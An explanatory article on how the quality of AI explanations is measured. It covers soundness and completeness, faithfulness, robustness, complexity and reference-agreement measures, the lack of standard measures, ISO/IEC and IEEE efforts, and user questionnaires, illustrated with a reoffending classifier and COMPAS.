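# Measuring the quality of AI explanations: explanation templates and what counts as a good measure

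## What an AI explanation is and what can be judged about it

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the part of AI research that tries to give people usable accounts of what AI models do. An explanation here is a statement, chart or coloured picture meant to show how a model works or why it produced a particular output. Explanations are in demand in places such as courts, hospitals and banks, where a model's output can change a person's life and its calculations may be too long for anyone to follow. Researchers have devised many ways of producing explanations but have not settled how to tell a good one from a bad one. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, suggested measuring the template that generates explanations, because a user study can cover only a few of its explanations.

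### A model that predicts reoffending

Suppose a court wants to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A developer collects records of past defendants that give each person's age, current charge, number of prior convictions, and whether they went on to reoffend. Age, charge and number of prior convictions are the model's features. The two possible answers, "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend", are its classes, and a model that assigns each case to a class is a classifier. The developer fits the classifier to one part of the records, the training set, and holds back another part, the test set, to measure how often the classifier is right about people whose records weren't used to fit it.

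We can plot every possible defendant as a point on a chart with axes for age, prior convictions and the charge. The classifier splits the chart into a region where it predicts reoffending and a region where it does not. The border between them is the decision boundary. Anyone who knew the whole boundary would know the classifier's output for every possible defendant.

Some models are simple enough that a person can read the decision boundary directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a classifier with three rules that an algorithm learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. The prediction for a man with no prior offences therefore changes from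 arrest to no arrest on his 21st birthday. That is an odd result, but a defence lawyer can see it in the rules and object.

Rudin compares this model with COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts, and reports that the two were about equally accurate on the Florida data. Nobody outside the company can read COMPAS's boundary, because the company keeps the full calculation secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire. Models that people can't read, whether because they are secret or because they are too complex, are called black boxes.

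### The kinds of explanation

The three-rule model needs no separate explanation, because the rules are the model. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this intrinsic interpretability and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method analyses a finished model without altering it. Most explanation methods for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are post-hoc. Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as the rule that led to a given defendant's prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many inputs, as the full list of three rules does.

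Feature attribution is among the most common forms of explanation. It gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output, say 0.4 for prior convictions, 0.1 for age and 0 for the charge. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how one well-known method, LIME, gets these numbers by fitting a simple linear model around the case in question. A heatmap shows attributions by colouring the parts of an image or a curve that counted most. Rudin objects that heatmaps show where the relevant information is in an image but not what the model does with it. For example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

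Other explanations point to similar cases. One of Dodge and Burnett's samples, for a defendant whom the model expects to reoffend, reports that 93 of the 151 matching people in the training set reoffended. A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction, such as one fewer prior conviction. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, which a language model may write. If text only puts an existing attribution into words, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, do not count it as a separate form of explanation and would evaluate the attribution instead.

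### Soundness and completeness

Explanations in all of these forms can be judged on soundness and completeness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) takes these terms from formal logic, where a system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of that system ("the whole truth").

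An explanation can be sound without being complete, and the reverse. Suppose the reoffending model adds up weighted points for age, charge and prior convictions. A judge who reads only that the defendant's four convictions raised the score has a sound but very incomplete explanation, because age and charge also counted. Suppose instead that the judge reads a rule that defendants under 25 with any conviction, or with a violent charge, will reoffend. This explanation covers all three features but is unsound, because the model uses weights instead of that rule, and the rule will sometimes give a different answer.

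Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. This argument works against an explanation that stands in for the entire model, but it has less force against a counterfactual, which can be exactly true of the model while covering very little of it. The argument rules out only the combination of perfect soundness and perfect completeness, at least for a model too complex to read.

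Kulesza and colleagues used a music recommender to test which of the two a designer should give up first. Their prototype found the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and took artists from them. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo or loudness. The researchers randomly assigned 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, to four groups. Each participant listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper to consult.

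| Group | What the "why this song" sheet described | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | The actual 100-tree model, with sample trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree approximating the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | The actual 100-tree model, with sample trees | 5 | No | No |
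| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. Each participant's mental model, meaning their internal picture of how the recommender worked, was scored from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones in these answers and in a final questionnaire.

Three of the four top scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness, and most of the medium group finished near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to do best. Completeness seems to have mattered more than soundness. Participants in the two high-completeness groups averaged 5.5 correct mentions of features, compared with 4.3 for the rest, and 4.6 incorrect mentions, compared with 6.3. High soundness alone made almost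 no difference to these counts, and the people who got true but partial explanations had some of the worst mental models.

Low soundness caused different problems. The group with the single-feature tree gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one participant could not see why the sheets kept mentioning loudness. But participants were poor at distinguishing inaccuracy from poor coverage, and their ratings for the two differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. Every participant also thought at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing every feature it used.

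Each group had only four or five people, so these findings are tentative. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the worst explanations were better than none. Later work suggests that more complete explanations help only if people can absorb them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better user critiques than summaries did. It also reports that people who could open up the detail step by step took in more of it, with about the same reported effort as those who read summaries.

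### The model, the explanation and the person

Kulesza and colleagues compared participants' beliefs with the recommender itself, so someone could read the sheet perfectly and still be wrong. For example, a participant lost credit for stating that the recommender followed a single path through a decision tree, which is roughly what the sheets in the medium- and low-soundness groups depicted.

The model, the explanation, and a person's resulting understanding can each be judged. A model is good if its predictions prove correct and it relies on the things it should. An explanation can be sound or unsound regardless of how good the model is. The reader's understanding shows in what they can do, such as predict the model's next output or catch its mistakes. Dembinsky and colleagues describe an explanation as a function that takes in a model and its prediction and returns, for example, a heatmap.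 A person then has to interpret the heatmap, and that step lies outside the function. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) likewise separates the information an explainer outputs from what users understand.

Good explanations do not reliably produce understanding, even in a laboratory. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would label a noisy curve A or B. The label depended on a peak or a valley somewhere in the curve. A heatmap marked its location, with 100, 85, 70 or 55% of the marked stretch in the right position. With fully correct heatmaps, people predicted 69% of the test cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With 70% correct heatmaps, they predicted 54.4% correctly, and lowering heatmap correctness to 55% made no meaningful difference.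 The comparison between 85 and 100% was inconclusive.

People with perfect heatmaps were split between those who did very well and those who stayed near chance, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of these 51 people named the peaks and valleys. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern, so measuring even "understanding" may require more than one test.

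Confusing the model with the explanation can also lead people to mark down a good explanation of a bad model. In the court example, the training records for one charge, driving without a licence, might happen to come only from a scheme for repeat offenders. The classifier would then learn to predict reoffending for nearly everyone on that charge. A 45-year-old with no record would get the prediction "will reoffend", with the counterfactual that on any other charge the prediction would have been "will not reoffend". This is a very good explanation because it is true, short and exposes the model's fault, but a judge who had to rate whether it made sense might well mark it down. Rudin cites a real fault of this type in medicine, where a neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which reflects the equipment and not what the scan shows of the patient.

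Suppose the developer repairs the records. The new model relies on age and prior convictions, gives the charge almost no weight, and does well on the test set. Someone attaches a written rationale: "The seriousness of the charge indicates a high risk." The judge finds this convincing because a judge might reason that way, but it misdescribes the model. It could also do harm, because a judge who believes the score already reflects the charge will not consider the charge separately. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible explanations which do not reflect a model's reasoning can leave users with faulty mental models and unwarranted trust.

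Checking that an explanation reproduces a model's outputs does not ensure that it correctly describes how the model calculates them. In the reoffending data that Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race. If a model used only age and criminal history, an imitation of it could therefore match most of its predictions using race. The explanation would then be "because they are black", even though the model did not use race.

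Rudin and colleagues think something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores, found a large weight on race and concluded that the score was biased. Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression and also found a large weight. But the regression assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line, and the relationship appears to be curved. They subtracted an estimated age effect and tried to predict the rest of the general score, with and without race among the inputs. The typical error of their most accurate method was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account, but they cannot confirm this while the formula stays secret. They are not defending the score, which they found had rated some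 people with long criminal records as low risk.

It is hard to tell from an explanation alone whether the model and the explanation method are working. An odd-looking heatmap may be the fault of either the model or the procedure that drew it, and a sensible-looking one may mean that both worked or that both failed. Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the four combinations of working and faulty models and explanation methods, and judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of them.

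The sentence about the seriousness of the charge would score close to zero for soundness, but the judge who read it might rate it highly. A developer who wants a single score for its quality has to decide whether to measure how true it is, how much of the model it covers, what the judge can now predict, or how satisfied the judge feels. The developer must also decide whether the score applies to that one sentence or to the method that generates a different sentence for each defendant.

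## The measures in use and the argument that none is standard

The cheapest way for a developer to score explanations is with a program, which needs no human judges. Researchers have proposed hundreds of these automatic measures. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, also cite the argument that user studies may favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that describe the model more accurately. The common measures test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it stays much the same when the input barely changes, how complex it is, or whether it agrees with a reference explanation that someone already considers correct.

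### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. One way to test this is to remove the features the explanation ranks as important and see whether the model's output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that propose some version of this test.

Suppose the reoffending model gives a defendant a 0.80 probability of reoffending, and an explanation attributes 0.4 to prior convictions, 0.1 to age and 0 to the charge. A program removes the features in that order and records the output after each removal. The score is the average drop:

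average drop = (1/K) × Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], for k = 1 to K

Here f(x) is the output for the full record, xₖ is the record without its k most important features, and K is the number of features. Suppose removing prior convictions lowers the output to 0.40, removing age as well lowers it to 0.30, and removing the charge too leaves it at 0.30. The drops from f(x) are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, and their average is 0.47.

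The program can also remove the least important features first. The output should then stay near its original value for as long as possible, because a large early drop would mean that the explanation had missed something the model uses. Here the output stays at 0.80 when the charge is removed, falls to 0.70 when age is also removed, and reaches 0.30 only when prior convictions are removed too. The average drop is 0.20. The gap between 0.47 and 0.20 is evidence that the explanation ranked the features correctly. A rationale that ranked the seriousness of the charge first, age second and prior convictions last would score 0.20, the lowest possible score for this defendant.

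A stricter version checks the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The attributions of the removed features should add up to the change in output. Here, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 equals the fall from 0.80 to 0.30. An explanation that attributed 0.3 to prior convictions and 0.2 to age would rank the features in the same order and get the same average drop, but it would understate by 0.1 the drop from removing prior convictions alone.

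When the explanation is a small model, such as a list of rules, a program can count how often the explanation and the original model give the same output. Rules that match the classifier for 90 of 100 test defendants would score 0.9. However, the COMPAS case suggests that an imitation can match a model's outputs while using different features.

The standard objection to removal tests is that they create inputs unlike any in the training data. Every defendant has an age, so the program has to replace it with something. If it uses zero, the model has to assess a newborn baby with four convictions. Its output could be almost anything, and a large drop might reflect how strange the record is rather than how much age matters. Images have the same problem, because a photograph with a grey square over the dog's face is also unlike the training photographs.

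One remedy, Remove and Retrain, deletes the supposedly important features from all the training data and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the features were informative. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the model, but the new model may have learned to rely on different features from the original. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that the result is also an average for the explanation method and does not assess the explanation of any one case.

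Removal tests can also miss features that the model uses. Suppose a model predicts reoffending for anyone who has more than three convictions or has been to prison, and a defendant meets both conditions. Removing either feature alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that removes one feature at a time would show no effect from either.

### Robustness

Two nearly identical defendants should usually get similar explanations. Robustness measures compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

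L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over nearby inputs x′

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars stand for a distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences. A lower L means a more robust explanation.

Suppose a defendant aged 30 gets attributions of 0.4 for prior convictions, 0.1 for age and 0 for the charge. Two other defendants, aged 31 and 29, have records that are otherwise identical. The 31-year-old gets 0.35, 0.15 and 0. These attributions differ from the first defendant's by 0.10 in total and the ages differ by one year, so the ratio is 0.10. The 29-year-old gets 0.1, 0.4 and 0, which gives a ratio of 0.60. L is the larger ratio, 0.60, and a judge comparing the three explanations would have reason to be puzzled.

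A program can do very well on this measure without using the model. If it gives every defendant the sentence "The score reflects your record", the explanation never changes and L is zero. Another test in Dembinsky and colleagues' review would catch this by scrambling the model's internal numbers and checking whether the explanations change, as they should if they depend on the model.

A harder problem is that a model can treat similar inputs in very different ways, and a faithful explanation then has to change too. Some versions of the measure try to allow for this by comparing only inputs that get the same prediction, but this isn't always enough. The three-rule classifier in Rudin's paper predicts an arrest for a man aged 20 with three prior offences and for a man aged 21 with three, but under different rules, so their explanations should differ.

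The number also depends on how the program measures distance. If the developer records age in months, the 0.10 in the example becomes about 0.008, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

### Complexity

People can take in only so much, so many researchers prefer short explanations. For a feature attribution, the simplest measure is the number of features above some threshold. The explanation with 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has two features above 0.05 but only one above 0.2. Entropy avoids the need for a threshold by measuring how widely the attributions are spread:

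H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. In the example the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so H is 0.72. It would be 0 if one feature had all the attribution and 1.58 if all three had equal shares.

A short explanation can still be wrong. For example, an explanation that gives all the weight to the charge has a perfect entropy of 0, even if the model ignores the charge. Shorter explanations also aren't always easier to understand, as Kulesza and colleagues' music study suggested.

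Scores for different forms of explanation are also hard to compare. Dembinsky and colleagues list 51 publications that measure size, but the unit may be features, rules, examples or words, and nobody has a way to convert between them.

### Agreement with a reference explanation

Comparison with a reference explanation is the most popular idea in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 publications. In 69 of them the reference comes from people, who might outline the part of a scan that shows a disease. A program can then compare the outline with the area that a heatmap marks:

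overlap = area in both / area in either

If the heatmap marks 100 pixels, the doctor's outline covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Another version, called the pointing game, tests only whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline, so the same heatmap could pass or fail.

Programs often score written explanations by counting the words or phrases they share with a reference text. An explanation that contradicts the reference can therefore score well. For example, "The charge raised the risk score" and "The charge lowered the risk score" share five of their six words.

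The main objection is that a human reference shows what a person would look at, which may not be what the model uses. For the neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a faithful heatmap would mark the word and score zero because it has no overlap with the doctor's outline, while an unfaithful one that marked the diseased lung would score well. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human references as a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness, where plausibility means how well an explanation fits human expectations. They add that trivial baselines, such as always marking the centre of the image, can also score well.

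The other 50 publications use artificial data in which the designer decides what determines the correct label. This is a much better test of faithfulness, but the designer still can't be sure how a trained model works, because it may predict the labels in some other way. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining a model whose workings they can read in full, such as a weighted sum. They then know the correct explanation, but a method that works on a weighted sum may not work on a neural network with millions of parameters.

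### Many measures under many names

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that XAI lacks standardised and reliable measures, and that methods are hard to compare because there is no known correct explanation. The full argument is that there are many measures, which go by different names, rank explanation methods differently, and have rarely been checked with people, so a developer who reports a high score has not shown much. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

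In a review published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues read 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that introduced an automatic measure or a new variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 measures, which the reviewers sorted into 41 groups. In half of the groups, the measures came from five or fewer publications, and in eight they came from only one.

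The count of 400 exaggerates the problem, because many of the measures differ only in their settings, and some variety is reasonable when explanations have several properties worth measuring. But a developer who has decided to measure faithfulness still has to choose among 18 groups of measures that address it directly, and few measures of any kind come with a threshold for a good score. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but researchers have used only two for explanations in ordinary language, the kind that chatbots produce. The reviewers think another 15 could be adapted for them.

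The names also cause confusion. Dembinsky and colleagues compared the terms in earlier frameworks and found the same ideas under several labels.

| Idea | Names in use |
|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model | Fidelity, faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness |
| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity, stability, robustness |
| The explanation is short or simple | Parsimony, compactness, complexity, simplicity |
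| The explanation fits what people expect | Plausibility, coherence, localization, comprehensibility |

Researchers discussed the same problem in spring 2025 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar report, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, includes a preliminary count by the philosopher Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties of XAI systems in 160 publications. Many of the properties were synonyms or overlapped.

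A word with two meanings causes more trouble than synonyms, which readers can translate with a table like the one above. Stumpf and colleagues give "consistency" as another term for stability, which is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for whether the same input gets the same explanation twice. A method that involves random sampling might do well on one and badly on the other, so a paper that reports "high consistency" has to define the term.

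### Whether the measures disagree

A measure of faithfulness and a measure of brevity will probably favour different explanations at times. A disagreement between two measures of faithfulness is more serious, and it can arise from a single setting.

Suppose a model calculates a risk score as 100, plus 10 points for each prior conviction, minus 2 points for each year of age. A 22-year-old with three convictions scores 86. Explanation A ranks prior convictions as the most important feature, and explanation B ranks age first. A developer tests both by removing each explanation's top feature and measuring how far the score falls. One version of the test sets the removed feature to zero, and the other sets it to its average in the training data, which is two for convictions and 37 for age.

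| Replacement value | Without prior convictions | Without age | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Score falls by 30 | Score rises by 44 | A |
| Average | Score falls by 10 | Score falls by 30 | B |

Both results are correct. This defendant's three convictions raise the score a lot compared with someone who has none, while the defendant's youth stands out in comparison with a typical defendant. The two versions measure different things, but a paper could report either as "faithfulness".

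This example shows that measures can disagree, but not how often they do on real models. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the measures against one another, and they leave open for future work when measures agree or contradict each other. They do report that, for counterfactuals, the choice of distance strongly affects the results. They also cite evidence that explanation methods often conflict about the same prediction. These conflicts are between methods rather than measures, but they make a trustworthy measure more necessary, because somebody has to decide which method to believe.

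Combining several scores into one does not produce a standard measure either. Researchers have proposed both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on which to use. The choice can change how explanations compare. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for simplicity, and another scores 0.6 for both. Both have an average of 0.6, but the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, is 0.45 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

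### How many papers test explanations with people

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 312 introduced an explanation method. One in three of those 312 supported the method only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users.

A more recent count is far lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, a large research database. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms that suggested human involvement, which left 253 papers. After setting aside 16 that were off topic, they read the rest and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

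The figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" near words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback", but the published list of search terms does not include "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 doctors" would have been counted as having no human test. The total of 18,254 also includes every paper that matched the keywords, so many of them may apply an existing method without claiming to improve it.

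Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten human tests, the true figure would be only 7%, rather than the 0.7% they found. But Nauta and colleagues' figure is one in five, nearly thirty times as high as 0.7%. The two counts cover different papers, and the higher one is probably a better guide to new methods at leading conferences. Even by that count, four out of five of those methods came without a user test.

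The 128 human tests that Suh and colleagues found were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge systems meant for doctors or pilots. Many asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or compared the new explanation with one that was clearly worse.

These counts support the argument only indirectly. They show how often researchers test explanation methods with people, but the premise is about whether researchers have checked the measures. Checking a measure means scoring a range of explanations automatically, having people use the same explanations, and seeing whether the scores predict how well people do. A user study that reports no automatic scores doesn't do this, however good it is. The counts do imply that there are few human results to compare measures with.

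Nauta and colleagues describe a widely used scheme by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which divides evaluation into tests with experts on real tasks, tests with lay people on simplified tasks, and automatic measures that substitute for both. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the automatic measures were most suitable once user studies had shown that people could understand the type of model being explained. Most of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed had no user study to build on.

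### Toolkits and formal standards

Researchers do have some tools in common. Quantus, a software library, lets them run established measures of feature attributions with the same code, and Compare-xAI offers a shared set of tests for explanation methods. If two teams use the same library with the same settings, their scores should be comparable, and they can avoid the disagreement over replacement values in the example above.

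The libraries leave the choice of measure and settings to the user. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found 86 measures in 17 toolkits. A team can run twenty measures and report only the five on which its method performs best, and the software does not prevent this.

Wider use of a few measures could also make those measures less reliable. Nauta and colleagues saw great promise in building measures of explanation quality into model training, so that developers could optimise for them. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure may stop being a reliable check once a method has been optimised for it. Many counterfactual methods already search for the smallest possible change, and researchers then score the results on how small that change is.

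Formal standards are a second reply. In September 2025, ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies for technology, published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. The document acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and offers "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines this as a property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. By that definition, an automatic score alone could not establish that a system is explainable, because explainability depends on what an audience can comprehend.

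The document includes a clause on evaluating the explainability component of a system, but its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply, which falls short of setting a score developers must reach. It is also a Technical Specification, a type of document ISO uses when a subject is not ready for a full International Standard.

The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 contains two definitions that come close to measures. "Behavioural accuracy" is the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. "Simulatability" is people's ability to use the information to work out the output in their heads. Neither definition specifies a task, a number of participants or a pass mark, so two companies could test simulatability in different ways and both claim to have used the term correctly.

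IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has also published a *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IEEE, 2024), which offers "measurable solutions" for evaluating explainability, according to its abstract. IEEE guides suggest good practice but do not impose requirements, so even a precise formula in this one would not be binding.

IEEE's *P2976 XAI* working group plans a more ambitious standard, the *Standard for XAI*, which would set mandatory requirements for a system to be recognised as partially or fully explainable. This would come much closer to the kind of standard that critics find missing, but it was still at the pre-draft stage in July 2024. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology treats explainability as an important part of trustworthy AI, according to Dembinsky and colleagues. This gives developers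 a goal but no method for scoring an explanation.

### Vocabulary, benchmark and validated instrument

Much of the dispute comes from the word "standard", which can mean a shared vocabulary, a shared benchmark or a validated instrument. Blood pressure is standard in all three senses, since doctors agree on what the term means, take readings in much the same way, and have long-running studies showing that high readings predict strokes. XAI has part of a shared vocabulary, several competing benchmarks, and no automatic measure validated by similar evidence.

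The ISO/IEC definitions and Dembinsky and colleagues' comparison of terms now provide the vocabulary, but people still need to adopt it, and they also disagree about what an explanation is. The March 2025 draft allows an explanation to express either a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. A sentence about the seriousness of the charge could therefore count as an explanation even if the model gave the charge almost no weight. At Dagstuhl, the AI researcher Peter Clark likewise described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Anyone who accepts this view will want to check whether the argument is correct and whether people can follow it, and removing features from the model does not test either of these.

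A shared benchmark would need everyone to run the same measures, with the same settings, on the same models and data. Toolkits and artificial datasets provide most of what this requires, at least for feature attributions. But there is no benchmark that every new method must pass. Without agreed thresholds, a developer can usually show only that one method scored higher than another or beat a random explanation. Closing this gap looks fairly easy, since it requires agreement more than new knowledge.

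The field may have good reasons not to agree on a single benchmark for every purpose. Stumpf and colleagues argue that an auditor who checks a hiring system for bias needs explanations that are faithful, stable and available for as many cases as possible. A developer who wants to repair a model should instead ask whether people who see the explanations improve the model more than people who don't. On this view, the field needs an accepted measure for each use, and having 41 groups of measures would be much less of a problem if developers knew which to use for each job.

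The most important missing piece is a validated instrument, and researchers cannot produce one just by agreeing on a measure. If they all adopted the average-drop score, with the same replacement values and software, their scores would be comparable but might still have nothing to do with whether a judge understands the model. Dembinsky and colleagues list as an open question how well measures fit the properties they are supposed to capture. To answer it for human understanding, researchers would have to compare the scores with results from people.

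## Goodness, satisfaction and understanding

Researchers can ask people how an explanation seems or test what they have learned from it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set out much of the vocabulary in *Metrics for Explainable AI* and revised it in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). In their terms, explanation goodness is a judgment about the explanation itself, which someone can make without using the system. Explanation satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system.

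Dodge and Burnett distinguish goodness from satisfaction by context, by who judges, and by timing. Only satisfaction depends on a task. Users judge it after they have finished the task, while researchers, ideally ones who did not design the system, can judge goodness at any time. In the court example, a researcher could assess "Your four prior convictions raised the score" before any court had installed the model. To measure satisfaction, the developer would need a judge who had used the model on some cases.

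### The checklist and the scale

Hoffman and colleagues offer one questionnaire for goodness and another for satisfaction. Researchers answer yes or no to the seven items on the goodness checklist. Users rate their agreement with each item on the satisfaction scale from 1 to 5.

| Subject | Goodness checklist | Satisfaction scale |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Helps me understand how the tool works | From it, I know how the tool works |
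| Satisfaction | Is satisfying | Is satisfying |
| Detail | Is sufficiently detailed | Has sufficient detail |
| Completeness | Is sufficiently complete | Seems complete |
| Use | Helps me know how to use the tool | Tells me how to use the tool |
| Goals | No item | Is useful to my goals |
| The tool's accuracy | Lets me know how accurate or reliable the tool is | Shows me how accurate the tool is |
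| Trust | Lets me know how trustworthy the tool is | Lets me judge when to trust the tool (2018 version only) |

The lists are nearly the same, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge, because they drew both from the same literature on what makes explanations good. The checklist even has an item on whether the explanation is satisfying. The two instruments differ in who answers and what that person has done beforehand.

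This makes it hard to regard goodness as independent of users. A researcher rating whether an explanation "helps me understand" can answer for themselves or guess how a user would answer. If they answer for themselves, the result amounts to a satisfaction survey of one expert who has no task. If they guess, they may be wrong, since a specialist could understand a printout of decision trees that would confuse a judge. Even "sufficiently detailed" depends on the purpose, because a judge deciding on bail needs different details from a developer looking for a fault. Hoffman and colleagues themselves hold that being an explanation is an interaction and not a property of statements.

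Some properties of an explanation do not depend on its reader, however. Whether four convictions raised the score is a fact about the model. Hoffman (2019) put "veridicality or fidelity" first in a list of goodness criteria. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page about the checklist in a toolkit for XAI researchers, also lists accuracy about the thing explained as a mark of a good explanation, but none of the checklist's seven items covers it. The item on accuracy concerns how often the tool is right, so a researcher could tick it for "This model is right 70% of the time and relies on the seriousness of the charge", even if the model ignored the charge.

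Goodness is best treated as a set of judgments that can be made without observing a user doing a task. These include soundness and completeness, which researchers can assess by comparing the explanation with the model. They also include clarity and usefulness, but judging those requires imagining a reader, and the assessor should specify who that reader is.

### What is known about the two instruments

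Evidence on the checklist is limited. According to XAITK, researchers have evaluated its validity, but data on its reliability would still be useful. Without such data, we don't know how often two researchers would tick different boxes for the same explanation.

Hoffman and colleagues showed a nine-item draft of the satisfaction scale to 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers and asked whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped an item about irrelevant details that many respondents found confusing. More than half of the respondents rated each of the other eight as essential or useful. Agreement averaged 0.60 among the computer scientists but only 0.43 among people with doctorates, on an index with a recommended minimum of 0.50. The exercise suggests that specialists find the questions relevant, but it does not test whether users' answers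 measure how satisfied they are.

They then asked eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's institute, to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.08). Two of the published figures also look wrong. Eight items worth at most 5 points each cannot add up to more than 40, and the reported test statistic of 0.455 is far too small for that p-value, although 4.55 would fit. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but ratings from eight people are weak evidence for that.

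The bad explanations were also bad in different ways. The one about cruise control is full of jargon such as "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor". According to the one about hurricanes, computers look up past storms that began in the same place and pick the most common path. This explanation is clear and fairly detailed, but a reader who knows nothing about forecasting could not tell that it is false. A lower average score for the bad explanations as a group therefore does not show that users can detect a false one.

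People's answers to the different items are consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers to different items move together, was 0.86 in the original work. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.75 for the same scale, and *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* reports 0.91. Researchers usually accept values above 0.70.

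However, alpha may also be high because people form one overall impression and repeat it for every item. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found signs of this with a different questionnaire. They asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for why a program had labelled a review as fake or genuine. One kind gave reasons in sentences, and the other highlighted words in the review. Ratings of satisfaction and of how understandable the explanations were had a correlation of about 0.99, so the questionnaire barely distinguished them. Ratings of mental effort were much more distinct, with correlations of 0.35 or less with everything else.

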